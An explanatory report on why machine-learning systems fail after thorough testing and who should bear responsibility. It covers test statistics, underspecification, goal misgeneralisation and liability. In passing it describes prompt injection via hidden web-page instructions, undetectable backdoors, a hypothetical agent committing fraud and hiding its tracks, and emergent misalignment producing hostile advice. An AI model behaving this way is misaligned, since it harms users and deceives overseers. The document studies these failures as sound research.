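# Unpredictable behaviour in learning systems after thorough testing: why it arises and who should bear the consequences

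## What is tested before a learning system is released, and what does responsibility for it mean?

A learning system is software whose behaviour comes from data. Its developers collect examples, and an automatic procedure adjusts the software until its answers fit them, so the developers do not write out what it should do in each case. Spam filters, chatbots such as ChatGPT and the vision software in driverless cars all work this way. Developers test these systems before release, often at great length, but a system that has met every safety requirement can still do something harmful that nobody expected. Engineers and statisticians study why this happens, while philosophers, economists and lawyers disagree about who should bear the consequences.

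The people involved usually fall into three groups. The developer trains the system, the deployer puts it into service, and the user operates it or talks to it. One company may do all of this, but often the parties barely know each other. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of a customer-service chatbot that one company designs around another company's system. The failures it lists include a system that cited a nonexistent reduced fare for bereaved passengers. It is not obvious to whom a passenger who relied on that answer should complain.

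### From written rules to fitted behaviour

A thermostat can run on a single written rule: if the room is colder than 18 degrees, switch the heating on. Anyone who can read the rule knows what the thermostat will do at 17 degrees, or at minus 60. If it goes wrong, an engineer can look for the faulty line.

Nobody can write a rule of that sort for recognising junk mail or a pedestrian in the rain. The developer instead takes a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights, and trains it. The function guesses at an example, the training procedure measures how wrong the guess was, and it shifts the weights slightly so as to shrink the error. Then it repeats the step, millions of times or more. In symbols, training searches for weights $w$ that make the average error

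$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_w(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

small, where $x_i$ is an example, $y_i$ is the right answer to it, $f_w(x_i)$ is the model's guess and $L$ is the penalty for the difference. Only the $n$ examples enter the sum. What the model does with any other input is a by-product of fitting these.

Training produces a long list of numbers, called weights, that an engineer cannot read like lines of code. The largest models have billions or trillions of them, and Bengio and colleagues report that researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next word across a huge body of text, a goal that overlaps only partly with the accuracy and helpfulness the developer wants. In post-training, the developer refines the model on chosen examples and rewards outputs that people prefer or that a program can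 check. Before release, developers typically alternate between post-training and testing, adjusting the model until its results meet their specification.

### The tests

The most basic check uses a held-out test set. The developer puts part of the data aside before training, and afterwards measures how well the model does on it. Without this precaution, a model that had only memorised its examples would look perfect. Rostamzadeh, Greer and colleagues (2021), in *Thinking Beyond Distributions in Testing Machine Learned Models*, accept that the method measures how well a model copes with fresh data of the same kind as the old, but point out that it guarantees nothing about behaviour in service. One of their objections is that the usual score is an average in which every example counts the same. Missing a child lowers the score no more than missing a drinks can. Suppose a developer tests a street-scene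 model on 10,000 photographs, of which 100 contain a pedestrian. If the model gets half of those 100 wrong and everything else right, it scores 99.5 per cent.

Testers use stress tests to find failures that an average score can hide. They collect or write awkward inputs, such as misspelt sentences or photographs in odd light, and check each kind separately. The practice comes from ordinary software engineering, where a tester writes down a condition and what will count as a pass. Rostamzadeh and colleagues note that even a medium-sized software project can take hundreds of hours of this work. In 2021 they found that machine-learning developers mostly treated it as an optional extra. Stress tests also cover only the difficulties that somebody has thought of.

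Developers use red-teaming to try to get round that limit. They hire people, or set up programs, to act as attackers and look for anything that makes the system misbehave. Unlike a fixed list of questions, a red team can change its approach as it learns where the system is weak. But what it finds depends on its members, instructions and tools, and on how many rounds it gets. Bengio and colleagues warn against treating a failure to find problems as proof of low risk, since red teams often miss bugs, particularly when they have little access or money.

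After testing, someone has to decide whether the results are good enough. A release criterion is a condition that a system must meet before it goes into service, or a threshold that obliges the developer to add precautions. In *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, OpenAI concluded that its model Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, meaning that, given the right tools and access, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's rules then called for stronger safeguards. Such decisions are based on more than test scores. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also lists outside research, expert opinion and what the company has learned from models already in use.

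Developers set most of these criteria for themselves. In early 2026 Bengio and colleagues described the industry's risk management as largely voluntary, with a few legal regimes starting to make parts of it mandatory. They knew of no established way to confirm, before release, that a developer was right to judge a given risk acceptable.

### What a pass amounts to

The release documents of 2026 give a fair idea of what "meeting the safety requirements" means in practice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5.5 reports many measurements, with mixed results. In extended conversations, the model handled requests about biological weapons better than its predecessor did, but requests about tracking and surveillance worse. Its results on election integrity were slightly lower, but within the margin of error. Anthropic also tested the model as an agent (a system that takes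 actions on a computer for its user) without the extra safeguards of the released product. Its search for critical-severity jailbreaks, meaning inputs that get round the safeguards, found no evidence of one. Overall, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour at odds with what people intend, to be low.

Judgements like this can change even when a model's scores stay the same. Three weeks earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 had raised the same estimate from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents during cybersecurity evaluations.

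A mathematician can prove that the rule in a thermostat set to 18 degrees switches the heating on at every lower temperature, including those no one has tried. Nobody can do this for a large learned model. According to Bengio and colleagues, computer scientists cannot yet offer even the robust numerical assurance that mature safety-critical industries often demand. Some developers would like to move towards such assurance with safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls them an aspiration and concedes how hard it will be to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

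When a developer says that a system has met its safety requirements, they mean that a particular version, tested on particular inputs with particular tools and safeguards switched on or off, produced results within limits that somebody chose. Those results can be strong evidence of how the system will behave after release, but this is still an inference from the inputs the developer tried to the inputs the system will receive in use. Systems with equal test scores can behave differently once they are in use, a condition that researchers call underspecification.

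### Three ways for things to go wrong

Imagine a robot that drives along rows of vegetables, picks out weeds with a camera and cuts them.

The robot works faultlessly for two seasons. Then a seed company releases a lettuce with a new, harmless coating against slugs, and by chance the coating makes the leaves look exactly like thistles to the robot's camera. The robot cuts down a whole field overnight. The coating did not exist when the developer ran the tests, and nobody had reason to suspect the resemblance. This is a malfunction, meaning harmful behaviour that no one using the system intended. It was also unforeseeable, in the sense that reasonable effort would not have revealed it. One could object that somebody might have predicted that the camera would one day misread *something*, and much of the dispute over foreseeability depends on how broadly one describes the failure.

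Suppose the developer had trained and tested the robot only on photographs taken around midday, then sold it to farms that weed at dusk. In the low light, it cuts through the irrigation hoses. The developer may have been honestly surprised, but the harm was foreseeable. Bengio and colleagues list changes in lighting among the documented causes of error in image recognition, and an afternoon's trial in a field would have exposed the problem.

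In a third case, the robot works properly, but a farmhand with a grudge marks the neighbour's seedlings as weeds and sends the robot through a gap in the hedge. This is misuse, which means that a person does harm by using a system for a purpose its developer forbids or never intended.

Some cases are harder to classify. In *The Case for AI Liability*, which argues that AI companies should pay for more of the harm they cause, the legal scholar Weil (2025) imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends fraudulent emails, steals people's identities and covers its tracks, so even a careful user would not have prevented or noticed the scheme. It looks like a crime, but it is a malfunction because no person intended it. Prompt injection is harder still to classify. An attacker hides instructions in a web page, and an agent that reads the page while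 working for someone else then acts against its own user. The attacker intends harm, but the attack succeeds only because the system cannot reliably tell its user's instructions from a stranger's.

### Four meanings of "responsible"

When the lettuces are gone, the farmer will want to know who is responsible, and he could mean several things by that. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes several senses of the word, using a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The four that matter most here are having caused the harm, owing an explanation, being to blame, and having to pay.

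Causal responsibility is the easiest kind to establish, but it settles the least. They count something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to bring about the result. The developer's choice of training data, the seed company's coating and the farmer's decision to buy the robot all count as causes, though none of these people need have done anything wrong.

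Porter and colleagues define a person as owing an explanation for a harm when that person was a cause of it, could have chosen otherwise, and was in a position to foresee the consequences. Others may then reasonably ask for that person's reasons. Blame also requires a failure to meet a moral duty or the standard of care and respect that people expect of one another, so someone may owe an explanation, have a good one, and deserve no resentment. A looser duty, to say what happened, seems to apply even where nobody could have foreseen the consequences. Developers know what data they used and what went wrong during development, and outsiders often do not, so an innocent developer may be the only party able to tell the farmer why he lost his crop.

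*Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) summarises the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI as grouping accountability and answerability under a single heading, moral responsibility, with another heading for the duties that come with a role. Those duties matter when deciding both who is to blame and who should pay, because it is hard to say that someone fell short without knowing what their job required.

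Legal liability determines who has to pay for harm. Negligence rules base liability on fault, so a person pays for harm caused by their failure to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, a person pays for the harm however careful they were.

Owing payment for harm is different from being to blame for it, though people often confuse the two. If a bakery's driver scrapes a parked car on his round, the bakery pays, even if the owner chose and trained him carefully. Lawyers call this vicarious liability, and, as *What's my role?* (2024) points out, it can fall on someone who made no causal contribution to the harm. The driver was at fault, but someone can owe payment even when nobody was. When hail dents a hired car overnight, the customer may owe the first few hundred pounds of the repair under her contract, though no one thinks worse of her. A person can also be to blame with no damage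 to pay for, as when a driver reads his messages through a red light and happens to hit nobody.

Porter and colleagues hold that the machine itself can cause harm and have tasks to perform, but that it cannot have legal or moral duties, be liable or be to blame, because it has no legal standing and cannot choose to act differently. *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), however, reports an experiment on bail decisions in which people assigned similar levels of blame and liability to AI systems and humans, though they assigned more tasks and obligations to the humans. A verdict against a program does not help the victim, because the program has no money and feels no reproach.

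In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona, and several of these senses of responsibility fell on one person, the safety driver. Porter and colleagues write that she had been negligent, and she pleaded guilty. Investigators had also documented engineering failures, but prosecutors did not charge the company's self-driving unit, and she alone was held criminally liable. Critics of such outcomes call the nearest human operator a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the shock of a crash.

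The two main questions in this subject are why learning systems can still behave in unexpected and harmful ways after long and careful testing, and who should bear the consequences when they do.

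## How much does a clean test record prove?

A system that never fails in many test runs could still have a true failure rate above zero. Statisticians can calculate how high that rate could plausibly be, and the same short calculation works for chatbots, flight software and driverless cars.

### The rule of three

Suppose each trial fails with the same probability $p$, and the outcome of one trial has no bearing on the next. A single trial goes well with probability $1-p$, two in a row go well with probability $(1-p)^2$, and $n$ in a row go well with probability $(1-p)^n$. The tester does not know $p$, but can ask how large it would have to be for a clean run to be a surprising piece of luck. By convention, surprising means a chance of 5 per cent, so the tester solves

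$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms of both sides gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is very nearly $-p$, so $np \approx 3$ and

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After n trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is about 1 per cent after 300 clean trials and about 0.1 per cent after 3,000. For 99 per cent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

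The bound means that a system with a failure rate above $3/n$ would fail at least once in more than 95 per cent of such tests. People often misread it as a 95 per cent chance that the tested system's failure rate is below $3/n$. That chance also depends on what the tester had reason to believe about the system beforehand.

Take a chatbot that recommends a lethal dose of a common medicine once in every 10 million conversations. Its developer tests it on a million conversations. The chance of seeing the failure at least once is

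$$1-(1-10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.095,$$

or about 10 per cent, so nine times out of ten the developer sees nothing wrong. If people then hold a billion conversations with the chatbot, it will give the lethal advice about 100 times. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in 10 million, the developer would need about 30 million clean trials, or about 47 million if a single failure turned up along the way. Somebody or something also has to judge all the answers. At a minute each, 30 million conversations would take one person about 250 working years.

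### Two results from 1993

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before chatbots existed. A common requirement in civil aviation is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that even this rate leaves about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

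In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test whether software meets a very strict reliability requirement. They first treated the software as a black box, feeding it inputs and judging its outputs without looking inside. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, testers running one copy would wait about 1.14 million years, on average, to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies running at the same time, they would wait about 114 years.

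Because programmers usually repair the faults they find, Butler and Finelli tried extrapolating from how quickly a program improves. They used data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to under 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the required level, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause the most failures tend to show up first, leaving those that rarely cause one. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

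Engineers have also tried using three versions of a program, written by separate teams, that vote on each answer. If each version failed once in a million runs, independently of the others, at least two would fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson that tested this assumption of independence with 27 versions and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One reason is that some inputs are hard to handle correctly, so an input that makes one version fail is more likely to make another fail. A developer who uses one learned model to check another may have the same problem.

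Littlewood and Strigini also asked what a tester should believe after a clean run. For a tester who starts with no useful knowledge of the failure rate, they found that after $t_0$ hours without failure, the probability of a further $t$ hours without failure is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}.$$

Setting $t = t_0$ gives one half, so a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. Other evidence can help, such as a simple design or a developer's good record, but less than one might hope. By a similar calculation, if a company's last ten products all met the requirement, the probability that the next one will is only 11/12.

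The software may still be good. Littlewood and Strigini mention American telephone switches that ran complex software and reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, but the evidence came from operating very many copies. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they complained that others had credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can show about software. They had never set one, because the limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developer can afford. By then, cheap computing had made enormous simulated tests possible, but these leave doubts about whether the simulator is accurate and whether the program that marks the answers can be trusted.

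According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 acknowledges that it is hard to demonstrate ultra-high reliability by statistical testing. Littlewood and Strigini objected that the aviation industry's software standard required a tiny failure probability but accepted weaker evidence because nobody could demonstrate so low a probability. So a system can meet every requirement in force without anyone showing that it is as safe as its regulators want.

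### Miles without a death

Driverless cars are the best-known example of this arithmetic. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, asked how far driverless cars would have to go without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that their rate was no higher. The rule of three gives

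$$\frac{3}{1.09\times10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

A fleet of 100 self-driving cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need 12.5 years without a death to show that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. Showing that the cars are better than people would take much longer. If their true death rate were 20 per cent below the human one, a test with an 80 per cent chance of confirming the difference would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years with the same fleet. Injuries are more common, so 3.9 million miles without one would be enough to show that the cars match the human rate of reported injuries. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show that these cars were safe by test-driving alone before selling them.

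Ten years later, a real fleet has driven about that far. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, counted 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June 2026. By Waymo's own estimate, its cars had about 3 crashes involving serious injury or death, 95 per cent fewer than the 58 expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body, made its own comparison over about 50 million of the earlier miles in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). It found 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries. The institute could not assess other companies in the same way because they do not publish their mileage.

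Waymo had no crashes with serious injuries in three of its five cities, but some of these clean records prove more than others. The table applies the rule of three to Waymo's figures.

| City | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected of human drivers | Upper bound for Waymo, per million miles | Human rate, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
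| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The upper bound is less than a third of the human rate in Los Angeles but above it in Atlanta, where average drivers would have had a clean record over the same distance about 15 per cent of the time.

Waymo says that it has not driven enough for a statistically significant result on deaths. Its total is just short of the required 275 million miles, and that figure assumes a record without deaths. In January 2025, a speeding SUV ran into a line of vehicles at a red light in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and one person died. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reported that Waymo was not at fault. The death still counts in this comparison, because the human death rate also includes crashes in which a given driver was blameless. One death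 raises the required distance to about 435 million miles.

The strongest evidence for the safety of these cars therefore came after release, from carrying passengers on public roads. Kalra and Paddock had expected something like this and recommended pilot schemes in which developers, insurers, government and consumers would share liability while the evidence accumulated.

### When the assumptions fail

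The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble real use, that someone recognises every failure, and that the system does not change. Developers can rarely be sure of all four.

Suppose a developer writes 1,000 test conversations and has a program reword each one in 1,000 ways, making a million trials. If all the versions of a conversation succeed or fail together, only 1,000 of the trials are independent, and the upper bound on the failure rate is three in a thousand instead of three in a million. Something similar can happen with a fleet of cars that all run the same software. Miller (2026) reported in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* that Waymo cars had repeatedly driven past ramp closures into construction sites. Thousands more cars on ordinary streets would have added millions of miles to the record without revealing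 this flaw.

The bound also applies only to the mix of inputs in the test. If a fraction $s$ of real use is of a kind that the test left out, the system might fail on all of it, so the bound becomes roughly

$$s+\frac{3}{n}.$$

If one real conversation in 1,000 is of an untested kind, even 30 million clean trials cannot rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000. Developers can reduce the gap between testing and real use by replaying real conversations from an earlier model, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. However, use may change after release (distribution shift). Attackers are a harder case because they do not choose inputs at random and will repeat any that work.

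Testers often pick difficult inputs on purpose, and a clean record on these may be worth more than the same number of ordinary trials. It is hard to say how much more without knowing how often such inputs come up. A bridge that holds 40 tonnes will also hold 30, so engineers can test a heavy load to learn about lighter ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this reasoning does not work for software. It tends to fail on particular, unobvious combinations of events, so passing a hard test does not guarantee that it will pass an easier one.

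A test can also come out clean because nobody noticed the failures. If the people or programs marking the answers catch only a fraction $d$ of the failures, the bound rises to

$$\frac{3}{dn}.$$

If the markers catch only half of the failures, the upper bound on the failure rate doubles. If they never recognise a certain kind of failure, such as a plausible reference to a court case that does not exist, no number of trials will give a bound for it. Even counting car crashes takes some judgement. The Insurance Institute's researchers read 736 crash reports and estimated that people would have reported only 22 per cent of the crashes to the police.

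Strictly speaking, a developer who changes the system should start the test record again from zero. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse the new fault could be. Ruling this out requires running the repaired program for a long time. Waymo's mileage combines many versions of its software, and the company says that splitting the record up would weaken the statistics. In a mailing-list discussion that Jones (2025) quotes in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Strigini defended RAND's calculation but said it assumes that neither the system nor its use changes. Chatbots are far from meeting that assumption, since their developers may release several models a year.

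### Could a proof replace the tests?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a written specification. Such a proof can cover infinitely many inputs, so the rule of three is not needed for the property proved.

For neural networks, the specification usually concerns small changes to one input. If the weeding robot correctly labels a photograph as a thistle, a verifier might try to prove that the label will stay the same as long as no pixel changes by more than 1 per cent. One method is to replace every pixel with the range of values it could take. The verifier works out the lowest and highest value that each unit in the first layer could then produce, uses those ranges to do the same for the second layer, and continues to the last. If the lowest possible score for "thistle" is above the highest possible score for every other label, the proof is complete. Otherwise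 the result is inconclusive, because the ranges are overestimates and tend to widen with each layer.

Exact methods avoid the overestimates by working through which units are on and which are off. A network with 300 units has up to $2^{300}$ combinations, so the work can become unmanageable. Researchers have still proved useful properties of small networks designed to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions. Looser methods can certify much larger image classifiers against small changes to a picture.

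These proofs would not have saved the lettuces that looked like thistles. Even with a sound proof that the network labelled thistle-like images consistently, the robot could still have cut down the field. Littlewood and Strigini point out more generally that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. For a chatbot, even writing the description is hard, because nobody has a mathematical definition of "dangerous medical advice" that covers every possible sentence. A developer could train a second model to recognise such advice, but the proof would then be only as reliable as that model.

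Proof is more promising for the ordinary code around a learned system. The robot's developer could write a few lines of code that stop the blades whenever the satellite receiver shows the robot outside the farm, and prove that this code works whatever the network does. If the receiver was accurate, that would prevent the robot from cutting anything in the neighbour's field, though it could still cut the wrong plants on the farm.

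Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that even clever testing cannot find some flaws. They studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that someone plants in a model and can later set off with specially altered inputs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a malicious trainer can make a backdoored version of any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. A tester who can only submit inputs and read outputs then has practically no chance of finding even one input on which the backdoored version differs from the original, even with as much computing power as is feasible. For certain training methods, the backdoor remains undetectable even to someone who can inspect the weights and the training data.

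A company that pays someone else to train its model could therefore test the model as carefully as anyone can and still miss a backdoor, so missing one would not show that the company had been careless. Some of the same researchers have since worked on removing backdoors without detecting them first, which the theorem does not rule out. The theorem is also about flaws that a skilled person has hidden on purpose, whereas testers find many accidental ones.

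## Why can two systems that pass the same tests behave differently in use?

A developer can train a model twice on the same data and get two models that score the same on tests but behave differently in use. This happens because the training data and the tests do not fully determine the model's behaviour, a condition called underspecification. Many settings of the weights fit the examples almost equally well, and training produces one of them. Which one it produces may depend on choices that nobody regards as part of the design, such as the random initial weights or the order of the training examples. A program generates both from a starting value called a random seed, so changing the seed may produce a different model.

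### Two robots and a red lettuce

Suppose the weeding robot judges plants by only two features. Let $x_1$ be $+1$ if a plant has spines and $-1$ if it is smooth, and let $x_2$ be $+1$ if its leaves are dull or dark and $-1$ if they are bright green. The right answer, $y$, is $+1$ for a thistle and $-1$ for a lettuce. The model computes

$$f_w(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2,$$

and the robot cuts the plant if the result is positive.

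In the training photographs, every thistle is spiny and dull and every lettuce is smooth and bright green, so $x_1=x_2=y$. The squared error is then the same for every photograph:

$$(y-w_1x_1-w_2x_2)^2=(1-w_1-w_2)^2.$$

Any two weights that add up to 1 bring this error to zero. A model with weights of 1 and 0 relies entirely on spines and one with weights of 0 and 1 relies entirely on colour, but both give the same answers for the photographs.

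Training usually shifts each weight by an amount that depends on how strongly that weight affects the error. Here both weights affect the error equally, so every step changes them by the same amount and the gap between them stays the same. A run that begins with random weights of 0.3 and 0.1 ends with 0.6 and 0.4, while one that begins with 0.1 and 0.3 ends with 0.4 and 0.6. Both models get every photograph right. If the developer tests them on 10,000 more of the same kind, both pass, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.03 per cent on each model's failure rate.

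Then a farmer plants red lettuce, which is smooth but not bright green, so $x_1=-1$ and $x_2=+1$. The first model computes $-0.6+0.4=-0.2$, and the robot leaves the lettuce alone. The second computes $-0.4+0.6=0.2$, and the robot cuts the lettuce down. If the two starting weights are equally likely to be the larger, half of all training runs will produce a robot that destroys the crop.

A million more photographs of the same plants would not change this, because each would add the same error again. Adding one photograph of a red lettuce would change it, because the error on that photograph is $(1-w_1+w_2)^2$. Only $w_1=1$ and $w_2=0$ bring both errors to zero, so a long enough training run would end with a model that relies on spines.

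Statisticians call the collection of models that score about equally well the Rashomon set, after Akira Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same killing. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines it by starting from a reference model $f_0$ that performs well enough. The set contains every model $f$, from the class $\mathcal{F}$ under consideration, whose error on the test data is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of the reference model's:

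$$\mathcal{R}_\epsilon=\{f\in\mathcal{F}:\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(f)\le\widehat{\mathrm{err}}(f_0)+\epsilon\}.$$

Models in this set can still give different answers to the same input, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Their error rates limit how often this can happen on the test data. When two models disagree about an example, at least one is wrong, so two models that each get 0.5 per cent of the test wrong can disagree on at most 1 per cent of it. No such limit applies to inputs that the test left out, such as the red lettuces, on which the two robots always disagreed even though they had agreed on every test photograph.

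### Fifty copies of one image classifier

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, identified underspecification as a key reason why learned models often behave badly in the real world. Engineers already knew of other reasons, such as poor training data, so the team needed experiments to isolate its effect. As D'Amour and Heller (2021) explain in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, they trained groups of models with the same data, design and training procedure, and changed only the random seed. They checked that the models' ordinary test scores were practically equal, then stress-tested them.

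In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies did almost equally well on ordinary test photographs. The researchers then tested them on versions of the photographs with pixelation, motion blur, or altered contrast and brightness. On some of these, accuracy varied between copies by orders of magnitude more than on the unaltered photographs. A copy's accuracy on one kind of alteration could also be a poor guide to its accuracy on another, so a developer could not rely on a single stress test to choose the best copy.

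Two medical experiments gave similar results. One group of models was trained to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. On pictures from a type of camera not used in training, their performance varied more than their ordinary scores suggested. Another group was trained to recognise skin conditions. Their overall accuracy hardly changed with the seed, but their accuracy for particular skin types did. A hospital choosing between two of these models by overall score could not have told which was more accurate for its darker-skinned patients.

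The team also trained models to predict acute kidney injury from electronic health records. The seed affected how much a model relied on physiological signals, which come from the patient's body, and how much on operational ones, which come from how the hospital works. For example, when staff order a blood test might help to predict illness, because doctors order urgent tests for patients who worry them. But a model that relies on this timing could make worse predictions when the hospital changes its rota.

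The team validated these research models only on randomly held-out data, whereas regulated medical devices face further checks. The experiments are still strong evidence, because a careless choice of data or design could not explain the differences. They may even understate the problem, since changing the seed produces only some of the models that would have passed.

### Language models trained more than once

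Few organisations can afford to train a large language model several times just to compare the results, so most of the direct evidence comes from small models. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained 45 models and added five existing ones, giving ten random seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. Some runs were outliers, though they differed from others of the same size only in their seed.

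In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) used half of these seeds to measure how much the copies' next-word predictions differed at each stage of training. At first the copies became more alike as they all learned which words are common. Then they grew apart as they began to use context, even though every copy was still getting better at predicting text. Later, copies of the larger models slowly became more alike again, while copies of the smallest ended training about as different from one another as they had begun.

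The average also hid a difference between kinds of word. The copies agreed well on common words and on grammatical ones such as "the", but they disagreed more on rare words after training than before it. A rare word, such as the name of a drug, can matter a good deal to the reader.

Many developers fine-tune an existing language model, continuing its training on a smaller set of examples, rather than train one from scratch. Seeds matter here too. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) points out that two fine-tuned copies can have the same accuracy but give different individual answers. For example, two copies could each be right 60 per cent of the time but agree in only 20 per cent of cases. That is the lowest agreement possible at that accuracy, because the copies can disagree only where at least one is wrong, and each is wrong in 40 per cent of cases.

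### Shortcuts and wrong goals

The robot that went by colour is an example of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argues that many of the known problems of deep learning are symptoms of it. D'Amour's team found another example in language models they built on Google's BERT. How heavily a model relied on correlations between gender and occupation depended on its seed. A model that relies on them may score well on text in which most of the nurses are women, then misread a sentence about a nurse called David.

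A related problem arises in reinforcement learning, where a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a numerical reward. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles. The only reward was 10 points for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end during training. After training, the researchers moved the coin to random places. The character still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

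Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The program keeps its skills in a new setting but behaves as if it were pursuing a different reward from the one its developers intended. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same points in training, so the score could not show which one the program had learned. A casual test might not have shown this either. In a later rerun of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the trained character reached the coin in 59 per cent of the test levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent (55.5 per cent), and kept running right even after missing it. Without the baseline, 59 per cent could have looked like partial success.

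Langosco's team also trained a program to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. They then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, and it chose the yellow gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials. The training had never separated colour from shape, so neither choice was wrong by its standard.

In these experiments, the same behaviour appeared with several different random seeds. Goal misgeneralisation is therefore harder to catch than the chance differences in the lettuce field example, because a developer who trained five copies and compared them would find that they behaved alike. Langosco and colleagues suggest that training tends to favour a substitute goal when it is simpler to learn than the intended one or provides more frequent feedback. If so, every copy may learn the same substitute goal.

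### From insecure code to hostility

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, mention answers that told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money, and called for the eradication of humanity. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases where training on a narrow task produces harmful behaviour on unrelated ones.

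The rate of misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that Betley's team had selected, and 6 per cent of the time on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance. The second figure is the better guide to how widely the effect spread. As a control, the team trained the model on the same flawed code but presented it as material for a security course. The hostile answers largely disappeared, so the flaws in the code could not have been the whole cause, and the apparent intention behind them seemed to matter.

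Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. For each subject they generated 6,000 questions, with one set of correct answers and two sets of incorrect ones. Training GPT-4o on the incorrect answers made it broadly misaligned, while training it on the correct ones did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, the model trained on bad advice about cars gave suggestions that included robbing a bank. Subtle errors, which are harder to spot when checking training data by eye, had slightly more effect than blatant ones.

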